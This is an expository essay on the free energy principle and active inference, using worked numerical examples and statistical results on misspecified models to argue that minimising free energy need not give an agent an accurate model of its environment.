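# Does Minimising Free Energy Give an Agent an Accurate Model of Its Environment?

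## Free energy, generative models and the environment

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of how things that persist, especially living things, stay within the narrow range of states they depend on. Karl Friston and his collaborators proposed it in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain. According to the principle, an organism perceives, learns and acts to lower a single quantity, variational free energy, which measures how badly its internal model accounts for what it senses. Active inference, an approach to modelling agents, grew out of the principle.

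Many texts in the field also claim that an agent that lowers its free energy ends up with a good model of the world around it. In *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) write that the agent represents the world through an internal model, and that as free energy falls "this model becomes a good model of the environment". *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (2025) gives a more recent version of the claim, in which the brain aims to reduce the difference between its model and the true causes of its sensory input.

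A model can account for everything an agent senses and still be false. Suppose a child believes that the light inside the refrigerator is always on. She has tested this dozens of times, and the light has been on whenever she opened the door. Her belief is false because the light comes on only when the door opens. An adult who knows about the switch in the door frame also expects to see the light on when the door opens. Whether free energy can separate the child's belief from the adult's depends on what the quantity contains.

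### The environment and the agent's model of it

The environment, or generative process, is whatever actually produces the agent's observations, including its responses to the agent's actions. For the child it consists of the lamp, the switch and the door. The generative model belongs to the agent. It is a joint probability distribution p(o,s) over observations o and hidden states s, where a hidden state is something that the agent has to infer because it cannot observe it directly. The distribution factors into two parts:

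p(o,s) = p(o|s) p(s)

The prior, p(s), gives the probability of each hidden state before the current observation. The likelihood, p(o|s), gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the prior as the organism's "beliefs" about the world before sensory input arrives, and the likelihood as its assumptions about how the world causes that input. In this literature, a belief is a probability distribution and doesn't imply conscious thought.

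Because "generative process" and "generative model" sound alike, some authors give them separate symbols. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write s* for the true state of the world and s for the agent's representation of it, and in their diagram the process and the model share only the observations. The formal definition in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (2016) uses R for the generative process, P for the generative model and Q for the agent's current belief. Da Costa and colleagues note in a figure caption that the model's hidden states "may or may not exist in the external world".

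When an observation arrives, Bayes' rule fixes what the agent should believe next, given its model:

p(s|o) = p(o|s) p(s) / p(o)

This is the exact posterior, meaning that it follows from the agent's model without error, whether or not the model is accurate. It is hard to compute because the denominator, p(o), is the sum of p(o|s)p(s) over every hidden state, and just thirty yes-or-no features of a scene make more than a billion states. The agent therefore uses an approximate posterior, q(s), which is its current belief about the hidden states, and adjusts it towards the exact one. Usually q(s) has to have a simplified form (it may treat several variables as independent, for example), and then it may never match the exact posterior.

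Surprisal is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability of an observation o under the agent's own model. It is 0 when p(o) is 1 and increases without limit as p(o) approaches 0. Because the logarithm is natural, surprisal is measured in nats. An agent may not feel surprised by an observation with high surprisal.

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

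KL[q(s) || p(s)] = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / p(s) )

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

The precision of a signal or belief is the inverse of the variance an agent assigns to it, and determines how much weight it gets. Suppose an agent expects a room to be at 20 degrees, with a variance of 4, and then reads 26 on a thermometer to which it assigns a variance of 1. Its new estimate is 24.8. If it assigns the thermometer a variance of 16, the same reading moves the estimate only to 21.2. These variances are part of the agent's generative model, so the variance it assigns to the thermometer may differ from the thermometer's real noise. Buckley and colleagues work through a version of the theory in which all the distributions are bell curves. Free energy in this version is largely a sum of squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision.

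### Variational free energy

Variational free energy, F, is the average difference between ln q(s) and ln p(o,s), where the average runs over the agent's current belief q. The joint distribution p(o,s) factors in two ways, either as p(s|o)p(o) or as p(o|s)p(s), and each yields a different way to read F. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, set the two side by side:

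F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

F = KL[q(s) || p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)] = complexity − accuracy

In the first form, F is surprisal plus the gap between the agent's belief and the exact posterior of its model. The gap cannot be negative, so F is an upper bound on surprisal. The agent cannot calculate F from this form because both terms contain p(o), which it cannot compute.

The second form has the same value and contains only quantities the agent has. Complexity is the divergence of the current belief from the prior, or how far the agent has had to change its mind. Accuracy is the average log probability of the observation under the states that the agent now thinks likely. In this technical sense, accuracy means fit to the observation under the agent's own likelihood, which is only one of several senses of the word. According to Whyte and colleagues, the complexity term is there because sensory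 input is noisy. An agent that fitted its beliefs as closely as possible to each new input would be fitting noise and would have to revise them constantly.

A small example shows how the terms behave. A woman in a ground-floor flat wonders whether anybody is home upstairs. She gives a prior probability of 0.5 to each of the two hidden states, somebody home (s = 1) and nobody home (s = 0). She then hears a creak from the ceiling (o = 1), which in her model has probability 0.9 if somebody is home and 0.2 if nobody is.

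Under her model, the creak had a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, so its surprisal is −ln 0.55 = 0.598 nats. The exact posterior probability that somebody is home is 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.818. Her free energy depends on how far she moves her belief towards that value.

| Belief that somebody is home, q(s = 1) | Gap to exact posterior | Surprisal | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
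| 0.5 (she keeps her prior) | 0.260 | 0.598 | 0 | −0.857 | 0.857 |
| 0.818 (she updates fully) | 0 | 0.598 | 0.219 | −0.379 | 0.598 |
| 1 (she becomes certain) | 0.201 | 0.598 | 0.693 | −0.105 | 0.799 |

(Some of the sums are off by one in the last digit because of rounding.) If she ignores the creak, complexity is zero but the fit is poor. Certainty gives the best fit of the three, but the added complexity outweighs the improvement in fit. The full update has the lowest F, which equals surprisal.

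Every p in this calculation is part of her generative model, which is how *Forced Friends* (2024) defines p. The environment affects F only through the observation o, and its true distribution does not appear in the formula. Suppose the upper flat has stood empty for a year and old pipes cause the creaks. The surprisal is still 0.598, the exact posterior is still 0.818, and the minimum of F is still 0.598.

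Introductions to the subject sometimes blur the difference between surprisal under the organism's model and surprisal under the environment's actual probabilities. Buckley and colleagues first define p(o) as the probability of an observation in a typical, habitable environment. Surprisal would then depend on the environment, and a fish out of water would be in an atypical situation whatever model it had. They then write of events that are atypical as measured by the organism's model. Only this second reading fits the mathematics. If the ceiling actually creaks on one evening in ten, the environmental reading gives the creak a surprisal of −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats. The woman's free energy is only 0.598 nats, so it is not an upper bound on surprisal in that sense.

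In the refrigerator example, the child's model gives probability 1 to a lit interior whenever she opens the door. Surprisal is 0 and her belief needs no revision, so F is 0, the lowest value possible for discrete observations. The adult's model also has an F of 0, so the true and false models have the same free energy on the observations that the child and the adult have.

### Three ways to lower it

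In active inference, an agent can lower its free energy by changing its beliefs (perception), the parameters of its model (learning), or what it observes (action).

Perception changes only q(s). In the table, it is the move from the first row to the second, which closes the gap between the agent's belief and the exact posterior. As Buckley and colleagues point out, perception cannot change surprisal, because surprisal depends only on the model and the observation.

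Learning adjusts the model itself, more slowly. The woman could raise her prior that somebody is home from 0.5 to 0.8, which would cut the surprisal of a creak from 0.598 to 0.274. She could also decide that empty flats creak more than she had thought and raise that likelihood from 0.2 to 0.5, for a surprisal of 0.357. Both changes make creaks less surprising, but they imply quite different views of the building. Da Costa and colleagues give a standard rule for learning a likelihood. The agent keeps a count for every pairing of a state with an observation. After each trial, it adds to the counts for the observation that occurred, in proportion to the probability it inferred for each state. After one creak the woman would add 0.818 to her count of creaks with somebody home and 0.182 to her count of creaks with nobody home, even if the flat were empty. Under the same rule, her confidence in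 her likelihood grows with every observation.

An agent can also reduce surprisal by acting to change what it observes. In the woman's model, silence has a probability of only 0.45 and a surprisal of 0.799, so a creak is more probable. If she knocks on the ceiling with a broom and the boards creak, her surprisal is lower than it would have been in silence, but she has learned nothing about who is upstairs. Acting to fit the model is usually more sensible than this. An animal whose model assigns high probability to a certain body temperature will move into the shade when it is too hot, which brings its sensations back into line with the model. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, describe two ways to improve the fit between model and data, which are changing the beliefs and changing the data. The entry on the principle in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive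 Science describes the agent as becoming more like the world in perception and learning, and the world as becoming more like the agent in action. An improved fit alone therefore does not show whether the agent or the world has changed.

### Expected free energy

An agent that plans has to choose before the observation arrives, so it cannot compute F for the outcome. Active inference agents score each policy π, meaning a sequence of actions, by its expected free energy G, and favour policies with a low score:

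G(π) = − (expected information gain) − (expected log preference)

The information term is the average of KL[q(s|o,π) || q(s|π)], which is how far the agent expects the coming observations to move its beliefs. The preference term is the average of ln p(o|C), where the preference prior p(o|C) is a distribution over observations that encodes what the agent seeks. Both averages run over the observations that the agent's own model predicts under the policy. When the predicted posteriors are exact, expected free energy can also be written as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the divergence of predicted observations from preferred ones, and ambiguity is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. Whyte and colleagues also subtract a novelty term, which rewards observations likely to change the agent's beliefs about its model's parameters.

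Suppose the woman has no preference between creaks and silence and gives each 0.5. If she listens, she expects to gain 0.275 nats of information about whether anybody is home, and G is 0.693 − 0.275 = 0.418. If she turns the radio up so loud that she would be as likely to report a creak as not, she expects to gain nothing, and G is 0.693. She therefore listens, because that has the lower G. But the 0.275 comes entirely from her likelihood, so her G for listening is also 0.418 in the building with the noisy pipes, where a creak carries no information about the neighbours.

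The usual argument for G is a reductio. Parr and Friston reason that if an agent acts on its prior beliefs about its own conduct, and its actions minimise free energy, it must hold the prior belief that it will choose policies with low expected free energy. Otherwise it would infer and pursue other policies, and so would not minimise free energy. Sajid and colleagues repeat the argument but concede that it does not settle how to construct the expected free energy. They mention an alternative whose agents do not seek information, and they keep the ambiguity term because they want to model curious agents. That is a reasonable modelling choice, but it means that curiosity, the part of the theory most likely to expose an agent to evidence against its model, comes from the particular form of G and does not follow from minimising F alone.

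### Brains, agents and things that persist

These ideas go by three names that differ in scope. Predictive processing, with its close relative predictive coding, is a theory that the brain predicts its sensory input from the top down and uses the errors to revise its predictions. Active inference is a theory of how agents, whether whole organisms or artificial systems, perceive and select policies. The free energy principle is a claim about anything that persists. According to the summary by Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, any self-organising system can be construed as minimising variational free energy if it maintains a steady state away from thermodynamic equilibrium and has a Markov blanket, a statistical boundary through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. They add that the mathematical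 assumptions behind this are substantial and still disputed.

Authors classify active inference differently. Millidge and colleagues count it and predictive coding as two process theories of the free energy principle, meaning concrete hypotheses about how a system might carry it out. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) object in *A tale of two densities* that writers have long conflated active inference with theories of the brain, and so have misdescribed what its generative models do.

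The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry includes rocks among the things the free energy principle applies to, and describes the principle as mathematics that no experiment could refute. On that reading, a thing looks to an outside observer as if it carried information about its surroundings. The claim that an agent's model becomes a good one also requires an agent with a definite generative model and a separately specified environment to check that model against. Active inference studies provide both, since the modeller writes down the process that generates the observations as well as the model the agent uses to explain them.

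## What it means for a model to be accurate

A modeller who has written down both the environment and the agent's model must decide what should agree with what before comparing them. There are four possible criteria for accuracy, and a model can satisfy each one without satisfying the next.

| Kind of accuracy | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Fit | The model gives high probability to past observations (the accuracy term in F). |
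| Prediction | Given everything observed so far, the model's probabilities for the next observation equal the environment's. |
| Structural match | The model's hidden states, and the links between them, correspond to states and causes in the environment. |
| Adequacy | The actions that the agent chooses with the model get it what it needs or prefers. |

Suppose a commuter notes on ten mornings whether her bus is late, and the bus is late at random, half the time. She believes that the delays follow a rota that repeats every ten days, and she initially gives equal probability to each of the 1,024 possible rotas. After ten mornings only one rota remains, and under it everything she saw had probability 1. Her accuracy term is therefore 0, the best possible value. Her neighbour, who believes that the delays are random, has an accuracy term of 10 × ln 0.5 = −6.93. The complexity term adds ln 1,024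 = 6.93 nats to her free energy and nothing to his, so both have a free energy of 6.93 over the ten mornings. But from the eleventh morning on, she is certain of outcomes that occur only half the time, and the chance that her rota correctly predicts the next ten mornings is 1 in 1,024.

A model can also predict perfectly and have the wrong structure. Suppose a lighthouse lamp sends out two beams in opposite directions and makes a quarter turn every second. The lamp cycles through four states, in which a sailor to the east sees darkness, a flash from one beam, darkness again, and a flash from the other beam. The sailor thinks the lamp is on a timer that switches it off and on. His model has only two states, but it produces the same sequence of darkness and flashes.

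More observations will not correct his model. If he begins with even odds on his two states and then sees darkness, his surprisal is 0.693 nats for that observation and 0 for every later one, because he now knows where the lamp is in its cycle. His mate has the true four-state model and begins with even odds on all four states. Her surprisal is the same as his at every step, although the darkness leaves her undecided between two states and nothing she sees afterwards will settle which is correct. The two models therefore have the same free energy at every step. An observer who gave them equal odds at the start and updated by Bayes' rule would still give them equal odds after a million flashes.

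The opposite mistake is also possible. If the light were a single lamp on a timer, the mate would be wrong to believe in two beams, but her predictions would still be perfect.

Structural match does not guarantee adequacy. A simulation of the atmosphere could represent every relevant process correctly, but if it took three days to run, it would be useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella tomorrow. A model can also be adequate without structural match or accurate prediction. A forager who believes that every mushroom is poisonous is wrong about most of them, but the belief keeps her safe as long as she has other food, and because she never eats a mushroom, she never finds out that she is wrong. Simulated agents can also do well with inaccurate models.

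### Behavioural equivalence

*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) gives a mathematical treatment of models that predict well without resembling the environment. It raises two objections to the view that the brain, by predicting its input, becomes a copy of its surroundings. The first is that the environment is necessarily more complex than the brain, which rules out an isomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence that preserves every connection. The second is that an agent needs only a model that captures whatever affects its ability to get what it prefers, rather than a copy. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) offers a milder version of the copying view, describing the agent's goal as a "synchronization" of model and environment.

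The paper points out that minimising F over beliefs leaves open how the agent's model relates to the environment. It also claims that free energy cannot fall to a satisfactory level if the model is wrong in some meaningful way. But the child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on has a false model and an F of 0, so the claim can hold only if "meaningful" errors are limited to those that affect what the agent observes or how well it does.

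In the simplest case, a coalgebra is a set of states with a rule that gives, for each state, the observation it emits and the state that follows each possible action. The environment and the generative model can both be written in this form, so they can be compared directly. In the paper, a smaller system is a model of a larger one if there is a map from the larger to the smaller that covers every state of the smaller and preserves the transitions. For the lighthouse, the map sends both dark states to "off" and both flashing states to "on". Turning the lamp one step and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then letting the sailor's imagined lamp switch. The map discards only the identity of the beam.

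A bisimulation pairs states of one system with states of the other, so that paired states emit the same observation and, after any given action, move to states that are also paired. It does not require a map from one system onto the other. Two states are behaviourally equivalent if they would emit the same observations under every possible series of actions. Under the paper's assumptions, a bisimulation can pair two states exactly when they are behaviourally equivalent.

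Accuracy is harder to define when chance is involved, and the paper considers three definitions. Suppose a device tosses a hidden coin every second and lights a bulb whenever the coin lands heads. A simple model of the device has a single state, in which the bulb lights with probability 0.5. The strictest definition compares the true states with the model's states one at a time, and requires them to give the same probabilities for observations and for moves into each group of equivalent states. The simple model fails because the bulb always lights in the device's heads state, but only half the time in the model's single state. The paper finds this definition too strict, since an agent may predict well without representing the true states.

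Another definition compares how Bayesian beliefs about each system develop over time. Because it averages over the observations, an outside observer cannot tell any two systems apart. Every model then counts as equivalent to every environment, so the definition is far too loose.

The paper favours distribution behavioural equivalence. This requires a probability distribution over the environment's states and one over the model's states to give the same probabilities for observations, both now and after any series of actions. An even distribution over heads and tails gives an even chance of light now and at every later second, so the single-state model meets this condition. According to the paper, this definition comes closest to what predictive processing claims, because it requires agreement in predictions but allows the model to be much simpler than the world.

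The paper describes systems that meet this standard as observationally indistinguishable, but the definition is weaker than that, because it moves the distributions forward without updating them on what the agent sees. Suppose the device tosses its coin only once, so that the bulb stays on or off for ever. Predicted from the start, the chance of light at each later second is still 0.5, so the single-state model still passes. Anybody watching the bulb would soon reject that model. After ten seconds of steady light, the model's total surprisal is 6.93 nats, against 0.693 for a model in which the coin stays as it fell. For two systems to agree fully in their predictions, their probabilities must also match after every series of observations, as they do for the lighthouse.

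The paper has further limits, most of which it acknowledges. It deals with perception, where the observations are given, and leaves learning and the choice of actions to future work. It uses only discrete probabilities. It also describes a match that already holds, not how an agent reaches one, so it defines a successful outcome without showing that lower free energy leads to it.

The restriction to perception matters even for the lighthouse. The formal definitions require the two systems to agree under every available action, but they do not explain which actions an agent will take. If the sailor could climb the tower and cover one beam, his model would no longer be equivalent to the real lamp, because covering the beam would make the light flash once every four seconds, which no lamp that simply alternates between two states can do. But if he never climbed the tower, he would have no occasion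 to discover the difference.

### Causal map or control device

Researchers disagree about whether a generative model needs to match the environment's structure at all. *Moderate Predictive Processing* quotes the philosopher Andy Clark's 2013 formulation that the model works by "schematically recapitulating" the causes behind its inputs. In *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, Williams develops the idea by comparing the model to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows stand for probabilistic dependence. In an accurate network, the pattern of arrows replicates the pattern of dependence in the domain it represents. On this account, the brain has a similar structure in the configuration of its synapses. The match covers only variables that matter to the organism, so the model need not be a complete copy of the environment.

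Defenders of this view often compare the model to a map. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* adopts Paweł Gładziejewski's account, in which a map represents something, guides its user's actions, can be used away from the terrain and lets its user detect errors. As Ramstead and colleagues explain the view, the resemblance between the model and the environment can be weaker than isomorphism, but the organism's success has to depend on it. A road map can meet this condition without showing any trees, but it would fail to guide its user if it put the towns in the wrong order.

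It is harder for an agent to detect errors in its model than for a traveller to detect errors in a map, because the traveller can look at the road. Kiefer and Hohwy (2018), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, propose a measure of misrepresentation that the agent itself can access, based on the gap between its belief and its model's exact posterior. But for the woman who hears creaks from an empty flat, this gap is 0 once she has updated fully, so the measure cannot reveal that her model is wrong about the building.

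Ramstead and colleagues reject the comparison of generative models to maps. They see a generative model as a control system. It contains expectations about what a creature of a given kind ought to sense, and the creature acts to fulfil them. They write that generative models "enable survival, rather than tracking truth". They give the example of moving a hand. Nothing in the environment corresponds to the movement until the organism makes it, so the model usually has more structure than the environment it is supposed to copy.

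This is convincing for movement, where expecting something can make it happen, but not for everything in a model. Someone reaching for a cup also has to estimate where the cup is, and expecting it to be closer will not bring it closer. An organism that controls its body by expectation still needs some of its other beliefs to fit the facts.

The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Ramstead and colleagues deny that brain states encode the generative model, which they think the organism's adaptive behaviour as a whole brings about. But they accept that the organism's internal states encode the approximate posterior and have structural similarities to the environment that help to guide action. Williams agrees that representation is not an end in itself for the brain, but replies that an organism may have to copy much of its environment in order to cope with it. The two sides still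 disagree mainly about which part of the agent resembles the environment and whether that resemblance counts as representation.

Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Multiscale integration*, take a position in between. They describe the generative model as correlational, and write that its correlations "ideally" map onto the environment's causal structure when the organism is thriving. But a model can get the causes wrong and still predict just as well. Someone who believed that a falling barometer causes rain could forecast the weather as well as anyone, but she would wrongly expect to prevent a storm by holding the needle still. Thriving doesn't guarantee that the correlations match the causal structure either, as the forager who avoids all mushrooms shows.

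The lighthouse example limits what the structural side can infer from good predictions. Its defenders can fairly call the sailor's two-state model a low-resolution map, since it merges states of the real lamp and keeps their order. A model with two beams predicts equally well, but they cannot call it a low-resolution map, because there is only one lamp on a timer and the model adds a distinction the world lacks. Observations alone give no reason to prefer one of two models that predict equally well, so any preference has to come from something else, such as a prior that favours fewer states.

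### What learning and survival could establish

One of the two main arguments that lowering free energy gives an agent a good model is based on learning. An agent that keeps adjusting its model to fit its observations better should, with enough observations, come to predict well. Because the agent learns only from observations, this argument can in general establish at most that its predictions will be correct. It can support the claim that the model's structure matches the environment's only where a different structure would have produced different observations.

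The other argument appeals to survival. On this view, an agent that stays within the narrow range of states it depends on must have a model of whatever could push it out. Some versions also claim that the agent's internal states synchronise with states outside. Survival is evidence of adequacy, but it is evidence of structural match only for the features of the environment that the agent must track to stay alive. Success with one argument would not establish the conclusion of the other, since the forager survives with false beliefs about mushrooms and the sailor can predict every flash without knowing where the rocks are.

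## The argument that learning makes the model accurate

Proponents of active inference usually state the link between free energy and accuracy without deriving it. Da Costa and colleagues write that the agent's model becomes a good one, explaining that its beliefs are "continuously updated to mirror the environment and its dynamics". In their example, an agent senses warmth, and minimising free energy ensures that its belief closely matches the true temperature of the heat source. Whyte and colleagues conclude that minimising free energy gives an agent a "generalisable" model of the world it senses, because the complexity term discourages it from fitting noise.

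Neither passage mentions the true distribution of observations, which is needed to judge the model's accuracy. Information theory provides a better argument, at least for an observer who cannot affect what she sees.

### From low free energy to good predictions

Let p*(o) be the true probability of an observation, and p(o) its probability under the observer's model. Over a long run, each observation turns up in proportion to p*(o), so her average surprisal is

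Σ p*(o) [−ln p(o)]

Adding and subtracting ln p*(o) inside the brackets splits this into two sums:

Σ p*(o) [−ln p*(o)] + Σ p*(o) ln( p*(o) / p(o) ) = H[p*] + KL[p* || p]

H[p*] is the entropy of the observations, the average surprisal of someone who knows the true probabilities. The KL divergence is the extra average surprisal from using the wrong ones.

The woman in the ground-floor flat assigns a probability of 0.55 to the ceiling creaking on a given evening. If it actually creaks on one evening in ten, her average surprisal is 0.778 nats an evening, of which 0.325 is entropy and 0.453 is divergence. Learning could reduce her average surprisal to a minimum of 0.325 nats, which she would reach only if her probability for a creak fell to 0.1.

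Free energy is never less than surprisal, so an observer with low average free energy has low average surprisal. Average surprisal is entropy plus divergence. A passive observer can't change the entropy, which depends only on the environment (an agent that acts can, by moving somewhere more predictable). She can therefore lastingly reduce her average surprisal only by reducing the divergence, which is zero only when her model's probabilities are the true ones.

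If this argument works, it shows that the model predicts accurately, which is more than fitting past data. The identity is beyond dispute, but the argument makes questionable assumptions about the bound, the available models and the data.

### A loose bound

Lowering an upper bound on a quantity need not lower the quantity. When the observer's belief only approximates the exact posterior of her model, the gap between the two adds to the average:

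average F = H[p*] + KL[p* || p] + average gap

Learning can reduce F by making the model truer, but also by moving to a model whose posterior is easier to approximate, even if that model is further from the truth.

Turner, Berkes and Sahani analyse a simple case of this in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models*. Variational expectation maximisation alternates between adjusting beliefs about hidden states and adjusting the model's parameters. (They define free energy with the opposite sign, so their learner maximises it.) Their model has two hidden quantities. At each time step, each quantity keeps a fraction λ of its value and gains some random noise. The observer sees only the sum of the two, with more noise added. They set λ to 0.9, drew more than 10,000 samples, and gave the learner the correct values of all the other parameters. With that much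 data, the value of λ that minimises surprisal is practically the true one.

The learner's approximate posterior is a mean-field approximation, which treats the hidden quantities as independent. In the exact posterior they are correlated over time, and the correlation gets stronger as λ rises. This widens the gap, so free energy is lowest at a value of λ below the true one. Working through their equations puts the minimum at about 0.74. By their measure of duration, a hidden value then seems to persist for little more than three steps, when it really persists for more than nine. More data would not help, because each new sample adds its own gap.

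A tighter bound does not always give better parameter estimates, because the bias depends on how much the gap varies with the parameters. A large gap that stays constant does no harm. When Turner and colleagues had the learner estimate the observation noise, one approximation that kept some of the correlations overestimated it and another underestimated it. The mean-field approximation is the loosest of the three, but its estimate fell between the other two and could be the best. They also found that the mean-field approximation does not carry uncertainty from one time step to the next, so a learner can be most confident when its approximation is poorest. Cheema's *Understanding Local Linearisation in Variational Gaussian Process State Space Models* proves that, for a more flexible class of time-series models, mean-field approximations bias the estimate of the noise in the hidden process.

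Active inference often uses approximations of this kind. Da Costa and colleagues have the agent treat hidden states at different times as independent for any given policy, partly because this is easier to teach. They add that the most recent software uses a more accurate approximation. The linear example doesn't show how large the bias would be in their discrete models, but there is no general reason for it to be zero.

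### Models that exclude the truth

Now suppose the woman's beliefs are exact, so there is no gap, but she never considers the true rate of creaks, which is still one evening in ten. She thinks the ceiling creaks on either one evening in five or one in fifty, and considers the two rates equally likely. Her model is misspecified because nothing in it reproduces the true probabilities.

Each evening multiplies her odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two rates gave to what happened. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses this kind of case to show informally where such beliefs end up. On an average evening, the logarithm of her odds on one in five changes by

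KL[p* || one in fifty] − KL[p* || one in five] = 0.0843 − 0.0367 = 0.0476

If she hears ten creaks in the first hundred evenings, her odds on one in five are 117 to 1. After a year at the same rate, they are more than thirty million to one, and she is almost certain of a rate twice the true one. The difference between one in fifty and the true rate of one in ten is smaller, but one in fifty loses because KL divergence heavily penalises a model that gives a low probability to something that happens fairly often.

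Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, Bayesian beliefs about a parameter concentrate on the values with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, whether or not any value is correct. By the identity above, these values also have the lowest average surprisal, which is how *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) defines them. An agent that minimises free energy with no restriction on its beliefs holds exactly the Bayesian posterior, so Berk's theorem applies to it too. Learning then makes the model as good as its form allows, as measured by KL divergence, and the best model of that form may be very good or very bad.

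The theorem's usual form requires independent observations from one unchanging distribution. The model must also give some probability to everything that can happen. The model of the commuter who believed in a ten-day rota doesn't meet this second condition. The first time the bus deviates from the only rota she hasn't ruled out, something happens that her model gave probability zero, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero.

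The prior matters as well, since a value with no prior probability near it can never gain any. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, assume a single closest distribution and a prior that gives positive probability to every set of distributions that do almost as well. They show by example that these assumptions aren't enough when the model contains infinitely many distributions, and add conditions on the model's size and shape. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, use similar conditions to work out how fast beliefs concentrate. These problems mainly affect very flexible models. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, shows that a family of standard models, including those for coin tosses and bell curves, avoids them under mild conditions.

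Beliefs may also fail to settle when two values are equally close to the truth. Suppose somebody keeps tossing a fair coin, and an observer starts out thinking that the chance of heads is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4. Each head triples her odds on 3/4 and each tail divides them by three. In a long enough run, heads will lead by ten, and her odds on 3/4 will be 59,049 to 1. Later, tails will lead by ten, and she will be just as sure of 1/4. She will keep changing her mind for ever, with strong evidence each time. Berk gave an example in which beliefs never converge, and contrasted it with correct models, in which beliefs settle on the true value.

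### Different explanations with the same predictions

As with the lighthouse, models that disagree about the causes can make the same perfect predictions. If the woman can learn every number in her model, she could conclude that the upper flat is always empty and that an empty flat creaks on one evening in ten. She could instead conclude that somebody is home on one evening in nine, that the boards creak on nine in ten of those evenings, and that an empty flat is silent. Both models give a creak its true probability of 0.1.

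*Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) points out that the best-fitting value of a parameter can differ from the value a statistician wants to know. Statisticians often assume the two are the same.

Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that the observer often comes to favour one explanation over others that fit equally well. In his main example, a worker with a disappointing career wonders about her ability q and her circumstances c, each between 0 and 1. Her model predicts two measures of success, with averages q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a known constant between 0 and 1. The true averages are both zero. She could have no ability (q = 0), in which case her circumstances make no difference, or she could have ability d in circumstances that exactly cancel it (q = c = d).

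Both explanations fit perfectly, but they differ in how many nearby settings fit almost perfectly. Near the first, q must be close to zero but c can take any value, while near the second, both q and c must be close to d. After t observations, the settings that are still plausible form a strip around the first explanation with a width of about 1/√t, and a disc around the second with a radius of about 1/√t. The disc's area shrinks faster than the strip's, so the odds in favour of the first explanation grow roughly in proportion to √t. As long as her prior is smooth and positive everywhere, its exact shape doesn't affect the outcome.

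The worker therefore becomes convinced that she has no ability, and she would become just as convinced if the truth were q = c = d, because the data would look the same. This counts against the idea that learning tends towards the true causes. Exact Bayesian updating can increasingly favour one of two equally good explanations for reasons unrelated to which is true.

### Too few observations

The identity concerns long-run averages, and an agent always has a finite number of observations. With few of them, the complexity term can give a false model the lower free energy. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One model says that it is fair. Another treats the chance of heads as unknown, with all values equally likely at the start. If exactly 60% of the tosses so far were heads and beliefs are exact, the free energies for the whole sequence are:

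| Tosses | Heads | F, fair coin | F, unknown chance of heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6 | 6.93 | 7.75 |
| 100 | 60 | 69.31 | 69.41 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 693.15 | 676.26 |

After a hundred tosses, the false fair-coin model still scores slightly better than the flexible one. The flexible model includes the true chance of heads, but it starts by spreading its probability over many wrong values as well, which lowers its score more than being wrong lowers the fair-coin model's.

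This is less serious than the other problems, since more data will correct it. The fair-coin model is also close to the truth, diverging from it by only 0.02 nats a toss. Small errors take many observations to detect because they have little effect on prediction, so Whyte and colleagues reasonably treat the complexity term as an aid to generalisation. But the term favours simpler models even when the truth is not simple, and an agent that has only a hundred observations in its lifetime may never move to a more accurate one.

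### A coin that alternates

Misspecification can be much harder to notice than a missing rate of creaks. Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails, and keeps alternating. One observer assumes that the tosses are independent and tries to learn the chance of heads, starting with all values equally likely. Another assumes that the coin alternates and is unsure only which side comes first.

| Tosses | First observer's estimate of the chance of heads | Standard deviation of her belief | Her average surprisal per toss | Average surprisal if the model includes alternation |
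| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.793 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.714 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.694 | 0.00007 |

Her estimate of the chance of heads settles at 0.5 and becomes steadily more precise. Average surprisal approaches ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and her free energy falls towards that value as she learns. Every sign available within her model suggests that learning is going well, even though she could have predicted every toss after the first.

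Her estimates are even slightly worse than always guessing 0.5. After an odd number of tosses, heads is one ahead, so she gives heads a probability above 0.5 just when tails is about to come up. After the first toss, for example, she gives heads a probability of 2/3.

The identity explains what has gone wrong, provided that p* covers the whole sequence. For a single toss taken at random, heads and tails each have a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is 0.693 and her divergence is zero, which would make her model perfect. For the sequence, the true probability of the next toss given the earlier ones is 1 or 0, so after the first toss the entropy is zero and the entire 0.693 is divergence. She cannot use her free energy to distinguish this sequence from a truly random one, because a random coin that happened to give equal numbers of heads and tails would leave her with exactly the same free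 energy and final beliefs. To know how much of her surprisal was unavoidable, she would need to know the entropy, which requires knowing p*.

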